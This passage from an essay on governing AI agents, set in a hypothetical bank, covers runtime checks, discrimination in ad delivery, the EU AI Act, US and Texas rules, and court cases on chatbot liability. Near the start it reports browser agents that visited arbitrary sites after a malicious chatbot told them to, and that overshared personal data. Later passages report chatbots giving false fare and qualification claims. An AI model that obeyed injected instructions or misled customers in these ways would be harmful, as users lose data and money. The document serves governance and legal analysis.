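IMDA advises organisations to prefer limits that work the same way every time, especially for higher-risk actions. It warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in a prompt, and that different users tend to write such instructions differently. When Google and Singapore government agencies tested agents that operate a web browser, they saw that a model's own judgement can be unreliable. In a significant number of cases, an agent filling in social assistance applications included unnecessary personal details. Some agents also visited arbitrary web addresses after a malicious chatbot told them to. A list of permitted sites would have blocked those visits regardless of how the model interpreted the chatbot's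 message.

Permissions leave the least to go wrong, but they are blunt. If the agent's list omits customers in arrears, the agent can't offer them a loan or tell them about a free debt helpline. A tested rule can block the loan offer and allow the helpline message, but only if the software has the right facts. The arrears list might be a month old, or two transfers of €1,500 might arrive at the same moment. If the software checks both against a running total of zero, both pass and the agent moves €3,000. The bank has to make the software reserve the first amount before it checks the second.

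A rule can also permit more than its author intended. Tencent's coding assistant lets users approve a type of command in advance, such as one that fetches a web page. IMDA gives the example of a later command that starts the same way but also writes an unexpected file. A rule that checked only the start of the command would allow it, but Tencent's software can require fresh approval if it flags the addition as suspicious.

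Some limits can't be written as fixed rules. Software can easily tell whether an email went to a barred customer, but not whether the email is misleading about what a loan costs. IMDA accepts that a model may be the best safeguard where a risk is hard to define, and recommends more monitoring or human review to catch what the model misses.

Companies already use stricter versions of these limits. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, told IMDA that before each monthly run of its payroll agent, the head of personnel issues a digital authorisation that lists the records the agent may use and caps the total payment. Secure hardware then blocks anything outside those limits, and the agent never sees salaries or bank details. The company sells this kind of technology and gives no error figures, but the case shows that runtime checks have moved beyond prototypes.

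### When permitted actions add up to harm

The main objection to runtime checks is that each action can pass while the actions together cause harm. For example, when the bank's personnel department borrows the agent for job adverts, the agent might move €200 at a time to the channels with the cheapest responses. Each transfer is below the cap, goes to an approved channel and appears in the log. After a month of such transfers, hardly any women may have seen the vacancy.

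Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) demonstrated a similar effect in *Discrimination through optimization*, years before companies had AI agents to buy their adverts. They advertised eleven kinds of job on Facebook, with five different images for each, and gave every advert the same target audience and bidding strategy. Their adverts for lumber jobs nevertheless went to an audience more than 90% male, while some of those for supermarket cashiers went to one 85% female. They estimated that adverts for taxi jobs reached an audience up to 75% Black.

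The skew arose in delivery, when the platform chooses who sees an advert. Facebook held an auction each time it had a space to fill, and took into account how relevant it expected each advert to be to that user. To test whether users' reactions caused the skew, Ali and colleagues made stereotypically male and female images so transparent that people saw only a white square. Facebook still delivered the adverts differently depending on the hidden image, so its software must have classified the images automatically.

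Budget also affected the audience, which was over 55% male when the same advert ran on a very low budget and under 45% male on a high one. This is probably because other advertisers bid more to reach women, so an advert with a low budget loses more of those auctions. A spending cap that protects the bank's money could therefore contribute to the harm. If the bank's agent spread its €2,000 over hundreds of small adverts, a smaller share of the people who saw them might be women.

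Ali and colleagues could draw conclusions only about their own adverts, and they did not call every skew wrong. A cosmetics advert that reaches mostly women is unlikely to break the law, but a job advert that reaches mostly men might.

### What platforms, regulators and auditors have done since

Facebook first responded by agreeing, in a legal settlement, to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit adverts by age or gender. This could not correct a skew that arose after advertisers had chosen a balanced audience.

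The US government then addressed delivery in a June 2022 settlement on housing adverts, which the Justice Department summarises on its case page *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Meta, Facebook's parent company, paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System. In January 2023, the two sides agreed on targets for the system, and the Justice Department said court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts.

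The system compares each group's share of an advert's impressions (the times the advert appears on someone's screen) with the share that group would receive if delivery matched the eligible audience. If e is a group's expected share and d is its actual share, then:

variance = ½ × the sum of |e − d| over all groups.

Suppose men and women should each receive 50% of the impressions of a job advert, but men get 70% and women get 30%. The variance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, so a fifth of the impressions would have to move from men to women. Meta's system measures the variance repeatedly while the advert runs, and raises or lowers its bids for individual users to close the gap. The settlement required a variance of no more than 10% by gender for 91.7% of housing adverts with at least 1,000 impressions, and by estimated race for 81% of them.

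Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran 36 pairs of identical adverts, one with Meta's mitigation system on and one with it off. In the 18 pairs that tested race, variance was always above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. This result makes Meta look somewhat better than it should, because the researchers could not see the true expected shares and estimated them from the adverts that ran with the system on, which were bound to be close to their own average. But the system did change delivery. An advert for a hair product had an audience that was 60–65% Black without the system and 43–44% Black when the researchers labelled it as a housing advert.

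When they labelled the same advert as a job or credit advert, the figure was 55–60%, much closer to the result with no correction. This comparison used only one advert on three audiences, but it suggests that the system did less where no court required it. Across all 36 pairs, adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average with the system on, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%.

European equality bodies have since examined job adverts. On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook showed adverts for "typically female professions" mainly to women. The institute held that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm, Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that France's rights watchdog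 made a similar finding of indirect discrimination that October, and that Meta rejected it. The watchdog had recommended changes within three months.

### Monitoring totals and groups

One answer to the objection is Meta's system, which uses a running total to decide how to handle the next action. The bank's daily cap is already a simpler version of this, since it refuses a €200 transfer because of what the agent spent that morning. The bank could also stop the agent from adding money to a job advert once women's share of the audience falls ten percentage points below their expected share. IMDA recommends setting such alert thresholds in advance and, for serious alerts, halting the agent until a person has reviewed the case.

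Adverts that reach few people are hard to monitor in this way. If women should make up half the audience of an advert that has reached 300 people, their share could easily be anywhere from 44% to 56% by chance. A marketing agent that tests dozens of versions may never show any one of them to enough people to make a skew detectable. The bank would have to combine the figures for all versions of the advert for the same vacancy.

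It would also have to count people instead of impressions. Imana and colleagues point out that an advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has equal impressions for men and women. Counting every advert equally creates another loophole. In a sample of political adverts, which they used because Meta publishes the data, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. A platform could therefore leave those adverts uncorrected and still meet an 81% target.

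Equal shares can also come from making one group worse off without helping the other. Imana and colleagues found that in four of six tests with the hair product advert, both of the groups they compared saw it less when Meta's system was on. When they instead split the budget between groups, they reached more people in every group, at a lower cost, than Meta's system did.

Balanced totals can hide unfairness at particular stages of hiring or within smaller groups. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audited Barcelona's public employment agency, where women made up 51.5% of those registered and 49.8% of those hired, a difference too small to be statistically significant. When the audit examined each stage, it found five disparities, including gaps in who reached the shortlist for full-time jobs and a disadvantage for women aged 46 to 55. Checking every combination of age, sex and type of job would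 reveal more gaps, but the groups would be smaller, so differences due to chance would be more common.

The data is often missing too. Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see their adverts, and the bank may have no lawful reason to collect that information. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which studies how to correct skew when demographic data is incomplete, notes that Meta's system covers only Meta's platforms and that advertisers cannot operate it themselves. If Meta's correction raises the price of a job advert by 12%, an agent that looks for cheap responses may move the money to a platform that makes no correction, and each transfer would be within the rules.

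The bank can check what its agent does, but it has no access to the platform's auction. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the same problem among AI agents, where failures can emerge from interactions that no single organisation's controls can reach. The bank could still refuse to advertise jobs on platforms that don't report who saw the ads.

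### Who writes the rules and who may change them

A runtime check enforces whatever rules it has, so much of the responsibility moves to the people who write them. Writing correct rules is harder than it sounds. In the payments example that Joshi and colleagues give, no rule permits an ordinary small payment. The engine refuses anything that no rule permits, so on a literal reading it would block every payment that lacks a treasury officer's approval. The example is deliberately short, and a trial run would expose the gap at once. A permission that is too broad is more dangerous, because nothing stops working to reveal the mistake.

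The bank's personnel department could benefit from that mistake. A rule that lets the marketing agent move up to €2,000 a day among approved channels doesn't restrict what the adverts are for. A transfer for job adverts would pass the check just as one for savings account adverts would, unless someone had labelled the two budgets differently and written a rule for each.

Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that writing such rules takes expertise in both governance and formal logic, which few teams have. They suggest that a language model could translate written policies into rules and that software could verify the result. That software could find contradictory rules, but someone would still have to decide whether a ten-point gap between men and women is acceptable in a job advert.

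IMDA would have senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data they may access, product teams design the agent's controls, and security teams set minimum safeguards. The head of marketing might then choose the €2,000 cap and an engineer might enter it. It is less clear who would choose the threshold for a job advert, since marketing built the agent, personnel is using it, and the compliance staff who know the law may be unaware of the agent.

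The power to change a rule needs as much protection as the rule itself. If the engineer can edit the cap without anyone else's consent, the agent's limit is whatever the engineer enters. The bank could see from AgenticRei's log that the rules had changed between two transfers, but it would need a separate record of who authorised the change to check that the right person had agreed to it.

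## The view that the law should set duties by use

Whoever writes the agent's rules at the bank also decides how strict they are. Marketing gains from a looser rule, while customers and job seekers, who had no say in it, bear most of the harm. Supporters of legal duties conclude that a firm should not decide alone when its experiment has become serious. They want the law to name the uses that can do serious harm and set duties for those uses, whatever the firm calls the project.

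Their argument is strongest where the harm is hard to see. People don't complain about a job advert they never see, so the bank could run a skewed agent for years without losing a customer. A bank that spends six months testing a credit agent may also lose business to rivals that do no testing. A duty that binds all of them removes that disadvantage.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the fullest law of this kind. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which lawyers call the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed its main duties. Those that matter most to the bank now begin on 2 December 2027, so most of what follows describes duties the bank does not yet have. Laws on discrimination, consumer credit and personal data already apply to the bank.

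### The exemption for research and testing

Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before anyone puts an AI system on the market or into service. A firm's first use of a system for its own purposes counts as putting it into service. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Omnibus left this rule unchanged.

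If the bank's engineers let the agent write to invented customers on a closed system, the exemption applies. It no longer applies at stage 2, when the agent writes to 5,000 real customers, even if the bank still calls the project a pilot. Losing the exemption changes little for the bank at that stage, because marketing emails are not a high-risk use and carry few duties. It matters more for credit. If the bank tests the agent by letting it pre-approve loans for 200 real customers, the test falls outside the exemption from the first customer.

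The boundary is harder to find once a system is in use. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, discusses companies that A/B test a new version of a system on some of their users. A regulator could treat such a test as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. Marketing departments run these tests all the time, so the bank would face this uncertainty early. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank on regulation, in a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported. These companies would benefit from a generous exemption, but Schnurr warns that one could undermine the Act.

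### Which uses are high-risk

Article 6 makes an AI system high-risk in two situations. The first concerns products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The second, which matters to the bank, concerns the uses listed in Annex III across eight areas, including employment and essential private services. The list is exhaustive, so a use that is not on it is not high-risk under this route, however much harm it does.

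A system's class depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply this test. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Public consultation on them ran until 23 July 2026, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page.

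In its draft guidelines, the European Commission says that human involvement does not remove a system from a listed use, which may surprise anyone used to grading agents by autonomy. The agent would still fall within Annex III if an employee reviewed and approved every one of its credit decisions. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems, so a firm cannot avoid the high-risk class by providing it.

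Annex III lists systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons (people, not companies) or set their credit scores. The bank's agent does this at stage 5. An agent that only assesses companies from their accounts falls outside the list. Under the draft guidelines, this is true even if the bank also checks an owner who is backing the company's loan. The bank could therefore move into business lending first without taking on any of the high-risk duties.

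**Job adverts.** The recruitment entry explicitly covers placing targeted job adverts. The European Commission's *Employment* page, a collection of worked examples, describes a system that studies people's browsing and characteristics to decide which social media users see a vacancy. The system is high-risk because it affects who can learn about the job. Adverts that only present the company as a good place to work, and aren't tied to a vacancy, are outside the list even if software optimises who sees them. The personnel department could move from an unlisted use to a listed one by adding a job title and a link to an application form to such an advert.

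The bank's borrowed agent does not fit the Commission's example perfectly. It divides money among channels, and the advertising platforms choose the viewers, so the bank could argue that its agent targets nobody. But where the money goes also affects who learns about the job, and the Commission gives that reason for classing its example as high-risk. The draft guidelines also treat several linked AI systems as one when their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, though it is less certain that this applies to an agent and a platform that belong to different companies. A cautious lawyer would tell the bank to assume that its agent is high-risk.

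Some systems with a listed use can still avoid the high-risk class. A provider may exempt a system that performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares an assessment, as long as it does not profile people. The Commission's examples include software that schedules interviews and software that acknowledges applications. It would not allow the exemption for targeted job adverts. The provider makes this judgement itself but must document it. Schnurr notes that authorities have a procedure for correcting providers who get it wrong.

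The EU's list has a gap at stage 4. It does not cover marketing a savings account or a loan, even if the agent steers expensive loans towards people who are short of money. A firm that treated the list as a complete guide to risk would take no special care at that stage.

### How lending the agent changes its legal class

Under the current text, which the European Commission's *Article 25* page reproduces, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes an ordinary system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk, even if it changes no code. Schnurr gives the example of a company that licenses a general chat system and builds a tool on it to rank job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk recruitment system, although the chat system itself stays the same.

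The same can happen when the bank's personnel department borrows the marketing agent. If choosing channels for job adverts counts as targeting them, the bank becomes a provider when the agent first spends money advertising a vacancy. The marketing department still uses the agent with the same software and the same €2,000 ceiling, and that use remains outside the high-risk class. Testing the software or listing the agent's permissions would not reveal the difference.

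Under the draft guidelines, a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the vendor presents it as suitable for almost any task and does not consistently exclude those uses. A ban on recruitment in the terms of service would not help a vendor whose sales brochure shows the agent recruiting. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, puts more weight on the customer, arguing that the user of a general-purpose tool determines its specific use and so may take on the provider's duties. The table follows the draft guidelines and assumes that the borrowed agent is high-risk.

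| What the vendor sold | Provider for job adverts | What the vendor owes | What the bank owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marketing agent, with nothing said about changing it for high-risk uses | The bank | Technical documents, known limitations and ways it fails, access for testing | Provider and deployer duties |
| A marketing agent, with a clear statement that nobody may turn it into a high-risk system | The bank | No cooperation under this rule | Provider and deployer duties |
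| A general business agent, promoted for any task | The vendor | Provider duties | Deployer duties |

The bank is worst off in the middle row, where it has to show that the agent meets the requirements but the vendor can decline to explain how the agent works. Schnurr points out that a separate rule on component suppliers might still oblige the vendor to help, but that the Act is unclear on this. A bank that expects its agent to take on new work would do better to settle in the original contract what help the vendor must give.

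### What providers and deployers owe

A provider has to manage the system's risks, use suitable data, write technical documentation, test the system's accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. Before anyone uses the system, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, and register it in an EU database. For credit and recruitment, the provider carries out this assessment itself, which weakens the claim that the law takes the decision away from firms. But the provider did not write the requirements, and an authority can demand the documents. A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

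Article 26, which the Omnibus did not amend, sets out what a deployer owes. For the bank's credit agent, the main duties are to:

- follow the provider's instructions;
- give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it;
- make sure that the data it feeds the agent is relevant and representative;
- monitor the agent, and suspend it and tell the provider if it presents a risk;
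- keep the agent's logs for at least six months;
- tell customers that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them.

Banks can meet some of these duties through the internal controls that financial law already requires. Before a bank first uses an AI system for credit, Article 27 also requires it to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. A private employer would not normally have to do this assessment for job adverts. Since the Omnibus, the bank can refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating material from it.

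The Act assigns all these duties to "the provider" or "the deployer", which here means the bank. It does not specify whether the head of personnel or the campaign manager must carry them out. If the bank's records still name the campaign manager, the bank could owe all of them without the only person on record knowing about any.

The Omnibus also removes an obstacle to finding discrimination by now letting deployers, in exceptional cases, process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias, even in systems that are not high-risk. Deployers must show that other data, including artificial data, would not be enough, and they must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. This gives the bank a possible legal basis for checking whether its loan offers disadvantage an ethnic group. It does not require the bank to check, or an advertising platform to hand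 over data about its users.

### Testing a high-risk use lawfully

A bank that wants to try the agent on real credit decisions without first meeting every requirement has two options. One is Article 60, which allows a provider, or a firm that intends to become one, to test a high-risk system in real-world conditions before putting it into service. The bank would need a testing plan approved by the authority, an entry in the EU database, and informed consent from the people taking part. It would also have to be able to reverse or ignore the agent's decisions. A test may last six months, with one extension of up to six more.

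This suits credit reasonably well. The bank could ask 1,000 customers for consent, let the agent recommend decisions and leave the final word to its lending staff. The customers who agree may differ from those who refuse, perhaps because they are more confident of getting a loan, so the results might not hold for everyone. Job adverts are harder because the people most likely to suffer are those who never see the advert, and the bank cannot easily ask for their consent. It could first run the agent on past advertising data and compare where the budget would have gone.

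The other option is a regulatory sandbox, a controlled programme in which a firm develops and tests a system under a plan agreed with a regulator. The plan can include real-world tests. If the bank follows the plan in good faith, it avoids fines under the Act, though it remains liable for harm to others. Every EU country must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than planned. The Omnibus also lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps enforce the Act, set up a sandbox for the whole EU. Credit systems that banks provide generally fall outside the EU-wide sandbox, so the bank would have to apply to a national one.

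Sandboxes help a firm that knows it is planning a high-risk use of AI. They do little about authority creep, because a personnel department that thinks it is borrowing an approved marketing tool has no reason to apply to one.

### The postponed dates

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its stated reasons were that the technical standards were late, that countries had been slow to set up their authorities, and that compliance was proving more burdensome than expected. These are good reasons to delay enforcement, but they also show how much has to be in place before a law of this kind can protect anyone.

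The delay matters more because of a grace period. If a high-risk system is already in service before the duties begin, they apply only once its design changes significantly after that date. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) If the bank started using the agent for credit in November 2027, it could continue without the new duties until the agent's design changed significantly. If it started in January 2028 with identical software, all the duties would apply immediately.

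Firms therefore have a reason to rush a risky use into service before the deadline and then avoid changing its design, even to make it safer. The bank may not benefit for long, because its vendor will probably replace the underlying model within a year or two, and a new model could well count as a significant change.

### US bank guidance that leaves agents out

American bank regulators have chosen to issue advice rather than impose duties. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which replaced guidance from 2011. The new guidance covers the quantitative models that banks use to estimate things like credit losses, and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

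A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It says banks should use their own risk management and governance practices to decide what controls such tools need. An American version of the bank would therefore have to govern its marketing agent without detailed instructions. If the agent used a conventional statistical model to predict who will repay, the guidance would cover that model but not the agent, which decides when to use the model and what to do with its predictions.

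There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. Banks validate a credit model largely by comparing its predictions with what borrowers later did. That method works poorly for an agent that writes emails, moves money and picks audiences, and a bank that used it anyway might gain false confidence.

This is still unfortunate, because the guidance contains some of the best official advice on gradual change. A bank may treat a minor model lightly, but should watch for conditions that would make the model important. When the bank extends a model beyond its original purpose, it should consider further analysis of the new use and review whether the existing controls are enough. If the bank had applied this advice to the marketing agent, it would have written down in advance that any involvement in lending or recruitment calls for a new review, which is in effect a re-approval trigger.

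A bank does not have to follow this advice, even for models that are in scope. The regulators state that they will not criticise a bank for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, announced that the three regulators planned a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request gathers views and creates no duties, though advice on agents may follow. The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models, one of the bank's riskiest uses, before the regulators had offered any advice on agents.

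### Texas and the case for lighter law

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bases its rules mainly on intent. It forbids developing or deploying AI in order to do certain harmful things, such as encouraging people to injure themselves or unlawfully discriminating against a protected group. A difference in outcomes between groups does not by itself prove intent to discriminate. For private companies, the Act has no equivalent of the EU's list of high-risk uses. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and a company normally has 60 days to correct a violation first. A federally insured bank satisfies the rule on discrimination if it complies with banking law.

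Texas also has a sandbox, in which a company can test a system for up to 36 months while the state suspends some of its licensing and regulatory requirements. The company must report regularly on the system's performance and risks, and the Act's core prohibitions still apply. A start-up with no compliance department would find this far more attractive than a conformity assessment.

Supporters of the lighter approach argue that fixed categories become outdated quickly, but this is a better reason to revise the categories quickly than to have none. The EU's experience partly supports their argument. Lawmakers wrote Annex III mostly with single-purpose systems in mind, and an agent that chooses offers for millions of people is not on the list. But the list names purposes rather than technologies, and lending and recruitment are no less important now than in 2024. The Commission must also review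 the list every year and can add uses without a new law, subject to conditions and to objections from the European Parliament and the member states.

The argument that categories deter useful trials is harder to answer. The EU's high-risk class doesn't depend on scale, so a bank that wants to use a credit agent for 50 customers has much the same duties as one using it for 2 million, unless it goes through a supervised test. Schnurr also worries that, on a strict reading, an employer could become the provider of a high-risk system if an employee in the personnel department asks a general AI assistant to summarise a few CVs. Many firms would then ban the assistant, and some applicants might get a less careful reading as a result. The duties haven't started, so the size of this effect is a guess.

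A test of intent has the opposite weakness, because it can miss discrimination that nobody intended. If the agent showed the bank's job adverts mostly to young men, but nobody at the bank meant to exclude women, the women would have little recourse under the Texas Act, although federal employment law might help them. The bank would be more exposed if someone there had seen the figures and let the agent carry on. Knowing about a skew is not the same as intending it, but a prosecutor could use that knowledge as evidence. An intent test might therefore give a bank that is worried about liability a reason not to check who sees its adverts.

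### When the use changes gradually

All of these approaches are easiest to apply when somebody decides to change what the agent does. But suppose the bank reaches stage 5 through small steps, each of which marketing sees as a way to waste fewer emails. The classifications below are inferences from the texts, and a lawyer might draw the line a step earlier or later.

| What the agent does | EU AI Act | US bank guidance |
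|---|---|---|
| Sends loan offers to customers who are likely to respond | Not a listed use | Agent out of scope |
| Leaves out customers in arrears | Probably still not a listed use | Agent out of scope |
| Uses income data to predict who can repay, and writes only to them | Probably high-risk | Repayment model in scope if it is a conventional one, agent still out |
| Tells those customers that they are pre-approved | High-risk | As above |

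The Texas Act has no column because its answer would not change. Without an intention to discriminate, no step breaches its rule on discrimination.

EU law draws a line in roughly the right place, between predicting who will accept a loan and predicting who can repay it. But the bank's staff may not notice when the agent moves from the first to the second. In the third step, an analyst adds income data because the bank is turning down too many applicants. The agent's documents still describe it as a marketing tool, which in a sense it still is.

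The Act's test for changes to a system, called substantial modification, applies only to systems that are already high-risk. It compares the changed system with the one the provider originally assessed, to determine whether an unplanned change affects compliance or alters the purpose. Until the third step, the bank's agent has no such assessment to compare against. Schnurr identifies the same difficulty with general-purpose tools that staff gradually start using for high-risk work, and a worse one with agents. An agent connected to systems across a company might contribute to hiring or lending while pursuing a broader goal, even though no one deployed it for that purpose. Applying Article 25 requires identifying who modified the purpose, and in such a case the answer may not be obvious.

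Even among high-risk systems, the test can miss some changes. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide how sensitive its alarms should be. An update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarm system was tested on the old scores and may now work less well, even though nobody has changed it. At the bank, recalibrating the model that predicts who is likely to respond could similarly affect an agent that uses its predictions to choose loan offers.

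Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check on whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification, weighed against the work the check creates for firms. He also suggests that the Office explain how the law treats ordinary systems that drift into high-risk use. For an agent like the bank's, the check would have to examine what the agent does, because its written purpose may not have changed since the trial. The check would also have to be frequent, because if the bank looked only once a year, the agent could judge the creditworthiness of all 2 million customers before anyone found out.

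## The view that the organisation using the agent answers for all it does

Legal duties that depend on an agent's use protect people only if someone notices when the use changes. A simpler rule avoids this weakness by making the deployer answer for whatever its agent does, even if nobody there decided it should. The bank would answer for its agent's credit decisions at stage 5 just as it did for the emails at stage 2.

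The bank chose the agent, decided which customers it could write to, and earns the money when an offer succeeds. It can lower the agent's spending ceiling, shorten its mailing list or switch it off. The company that built the underlying model may not know that the bank uses it to choose offers.

Customers can also identify the bank more easily than the model's developer. Someone who receives an email with the wrong interest rate knows which bank sent it, but not whose model wrote it. To win a claim against the developer, they might have to prove a fault in software they have never seen. The bank has the agent's logs and a contract with the vendor, so it is better placed to compensate the customer first and then try to recover the money from the vendor.

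Making the deployer pay also gives it a reason to prevent mistakes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and liability, argues that firms invest in testing and monitoring when they may have to pay for negligence, and have less reason to plan carefully when they are immune from liability.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on this question is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are discounted fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to a page stating that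 customers could not claim the fare after they had travelled.

Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for 794.98 and 845.38 Canadian dollars, and applied for the discount on 17 November. The airline refused. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt still got no refund.

Air Canada argued that Moffatt had not followed the correct procedure and could have found it on the linked page. It also relied on contract terms that it never showed the tribunal. Its most famous argument was that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity". Later accounts often attribute Rivers's phrase to the airline, which barely explained its argument.

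Rivers called the argument "a remarkable submission" and said Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or the chatbot. He found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it owed Moffatt a duty of care, its statement was misleading, it had not taken reasonable care to make the statement accurate, and Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. He added that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another.

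Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, a total of $812.02. The case has had far more influence than the size of the award or the tribunal's rank would suggest. But it supports a narrower rule than people often take from it, because Rivers found that Air Canada had been careless and so did not have to decide whether a careful company would also have been liable.

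### Later rulings on chatbots and agents

A German court has since considered the question in much more detail. In April 2025 the website chatbot of Aesthetify, a company that offers beauty treatments, stated that the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Both are doctors, but neither has a specialist qualification. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop making such claims, under threat of a fine of up to €250,000 or detention of its managing directors. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organisation, has published the judgment.

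Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that nobody could establish why it had given those answers, and that an outside firm had built it using only accurate material. The court treated the chatbot as a technical tool that the company had enough control over, and its answers as the company's own conduct. As evidence of control, the court noted that after the complaint, Aesthetify had an instruction added to the prompt and a filter installed to block the German word for a medical specialist, and the false answers stopped.

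The court also rejected the argument that customers know they should check what a chatbot tells them. It thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and observed that Aesthetify would be unlikely to install a chatbot that its customers distrusted. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, so the ruling may not be final. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court rejected a similar argument in June 2026, when it held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results.

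The most important ruling on an agent that takes actions came from the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit on 4 August 2026. Amazon had sued Perplexity under a federal anti-hacking law and a similar Californian one over the AI assistant in Perplexity's web browser, which can shop on Amazon for its user. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant sent screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity, which sent back instructions. Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's, so the court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon and that the assistant was "a tool, not a person".

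A bank that uses a vendor's agent is in a similar position to that user. If its agent logged in to an advertising platform in breach of the platform's terms, the platform might have a claim against the bank. But the ruling gives the deployer view only limited support, because it concerned a preliminary injunction and those two laws. McCarthy (2026) notes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts. The result might differ for an agent that has more autonomy or connects directly to a website from its developer's servers.

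A Chinese court reached the opposite result. An AI app gave a user the wrong address for a university campus, promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that the user sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there and lost in January 2026. According to Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG, the court held that AI is not a legal subject and cannot represent anyone, so the promise did not bind the app's provider. The provider would be liable only if it was itself at fault.

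None of the German, American and Chinese courts treated AI as a legal person, but they drew different conclusions from this. The court in Hamm attributed the chatbot's words to the company, Aesthetify, while the court in Hangzhou attributed the AI's promise to no one. The facts probably explain much of the difference. Aesthetify used its chatbot to sell its own services, whereas the Chinese app answered a general question about someone else's university. A bank's agent that quotes the bank's own rates is much closer to Aesthetify's chatbot.

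### The defence that California removed

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to civil lawsuits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm. It bars these defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*, a guide by the law firm Baker Botts, explains that the law covers the whole supply chain, from the model's developer to a deployer that knows little about how the model works.

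The final text, which CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025) reproduces, lets defendants keep their other defences. They may present evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and whether someone else was at fault. Legislators added this protection in September 2025, after business groups warned that courts might otherwise exclude any evidence about an AI system. The Assembly then approved the bill 78 to 0.

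AB 316 does not create strict liability, under which a defendant pays for harm however careful it was. Suppose the bank's agent emails a Californian customer a savings rate of 5% when the account pays 3%, and the customer sues for negligence. The customer still has to prove that the bank owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused a loss. The result depends on what the bank did:

| What the bank did | Under strict liability | Under negligence law with AB 316 |
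|---|---|---|
| Never compared the agent's emails with its list of rates | Customer wins | Customer probably wins |
| Compared every email with the list, but a fault that no reasonable test would have found let this one through | Customer wins | Bank probably wins |

In neither case may the bank argue that the agent acted on its own. The argument would have added little to its defence anyway, because negligence depends on how careful the bank was. In the legislature's example, a company skips safety tests on navigation software for self-driving cars, and a car then accelerates at a road closure and injures a pedestrian. The company is liable because it skipped the tests, regardless of what the software "decided".

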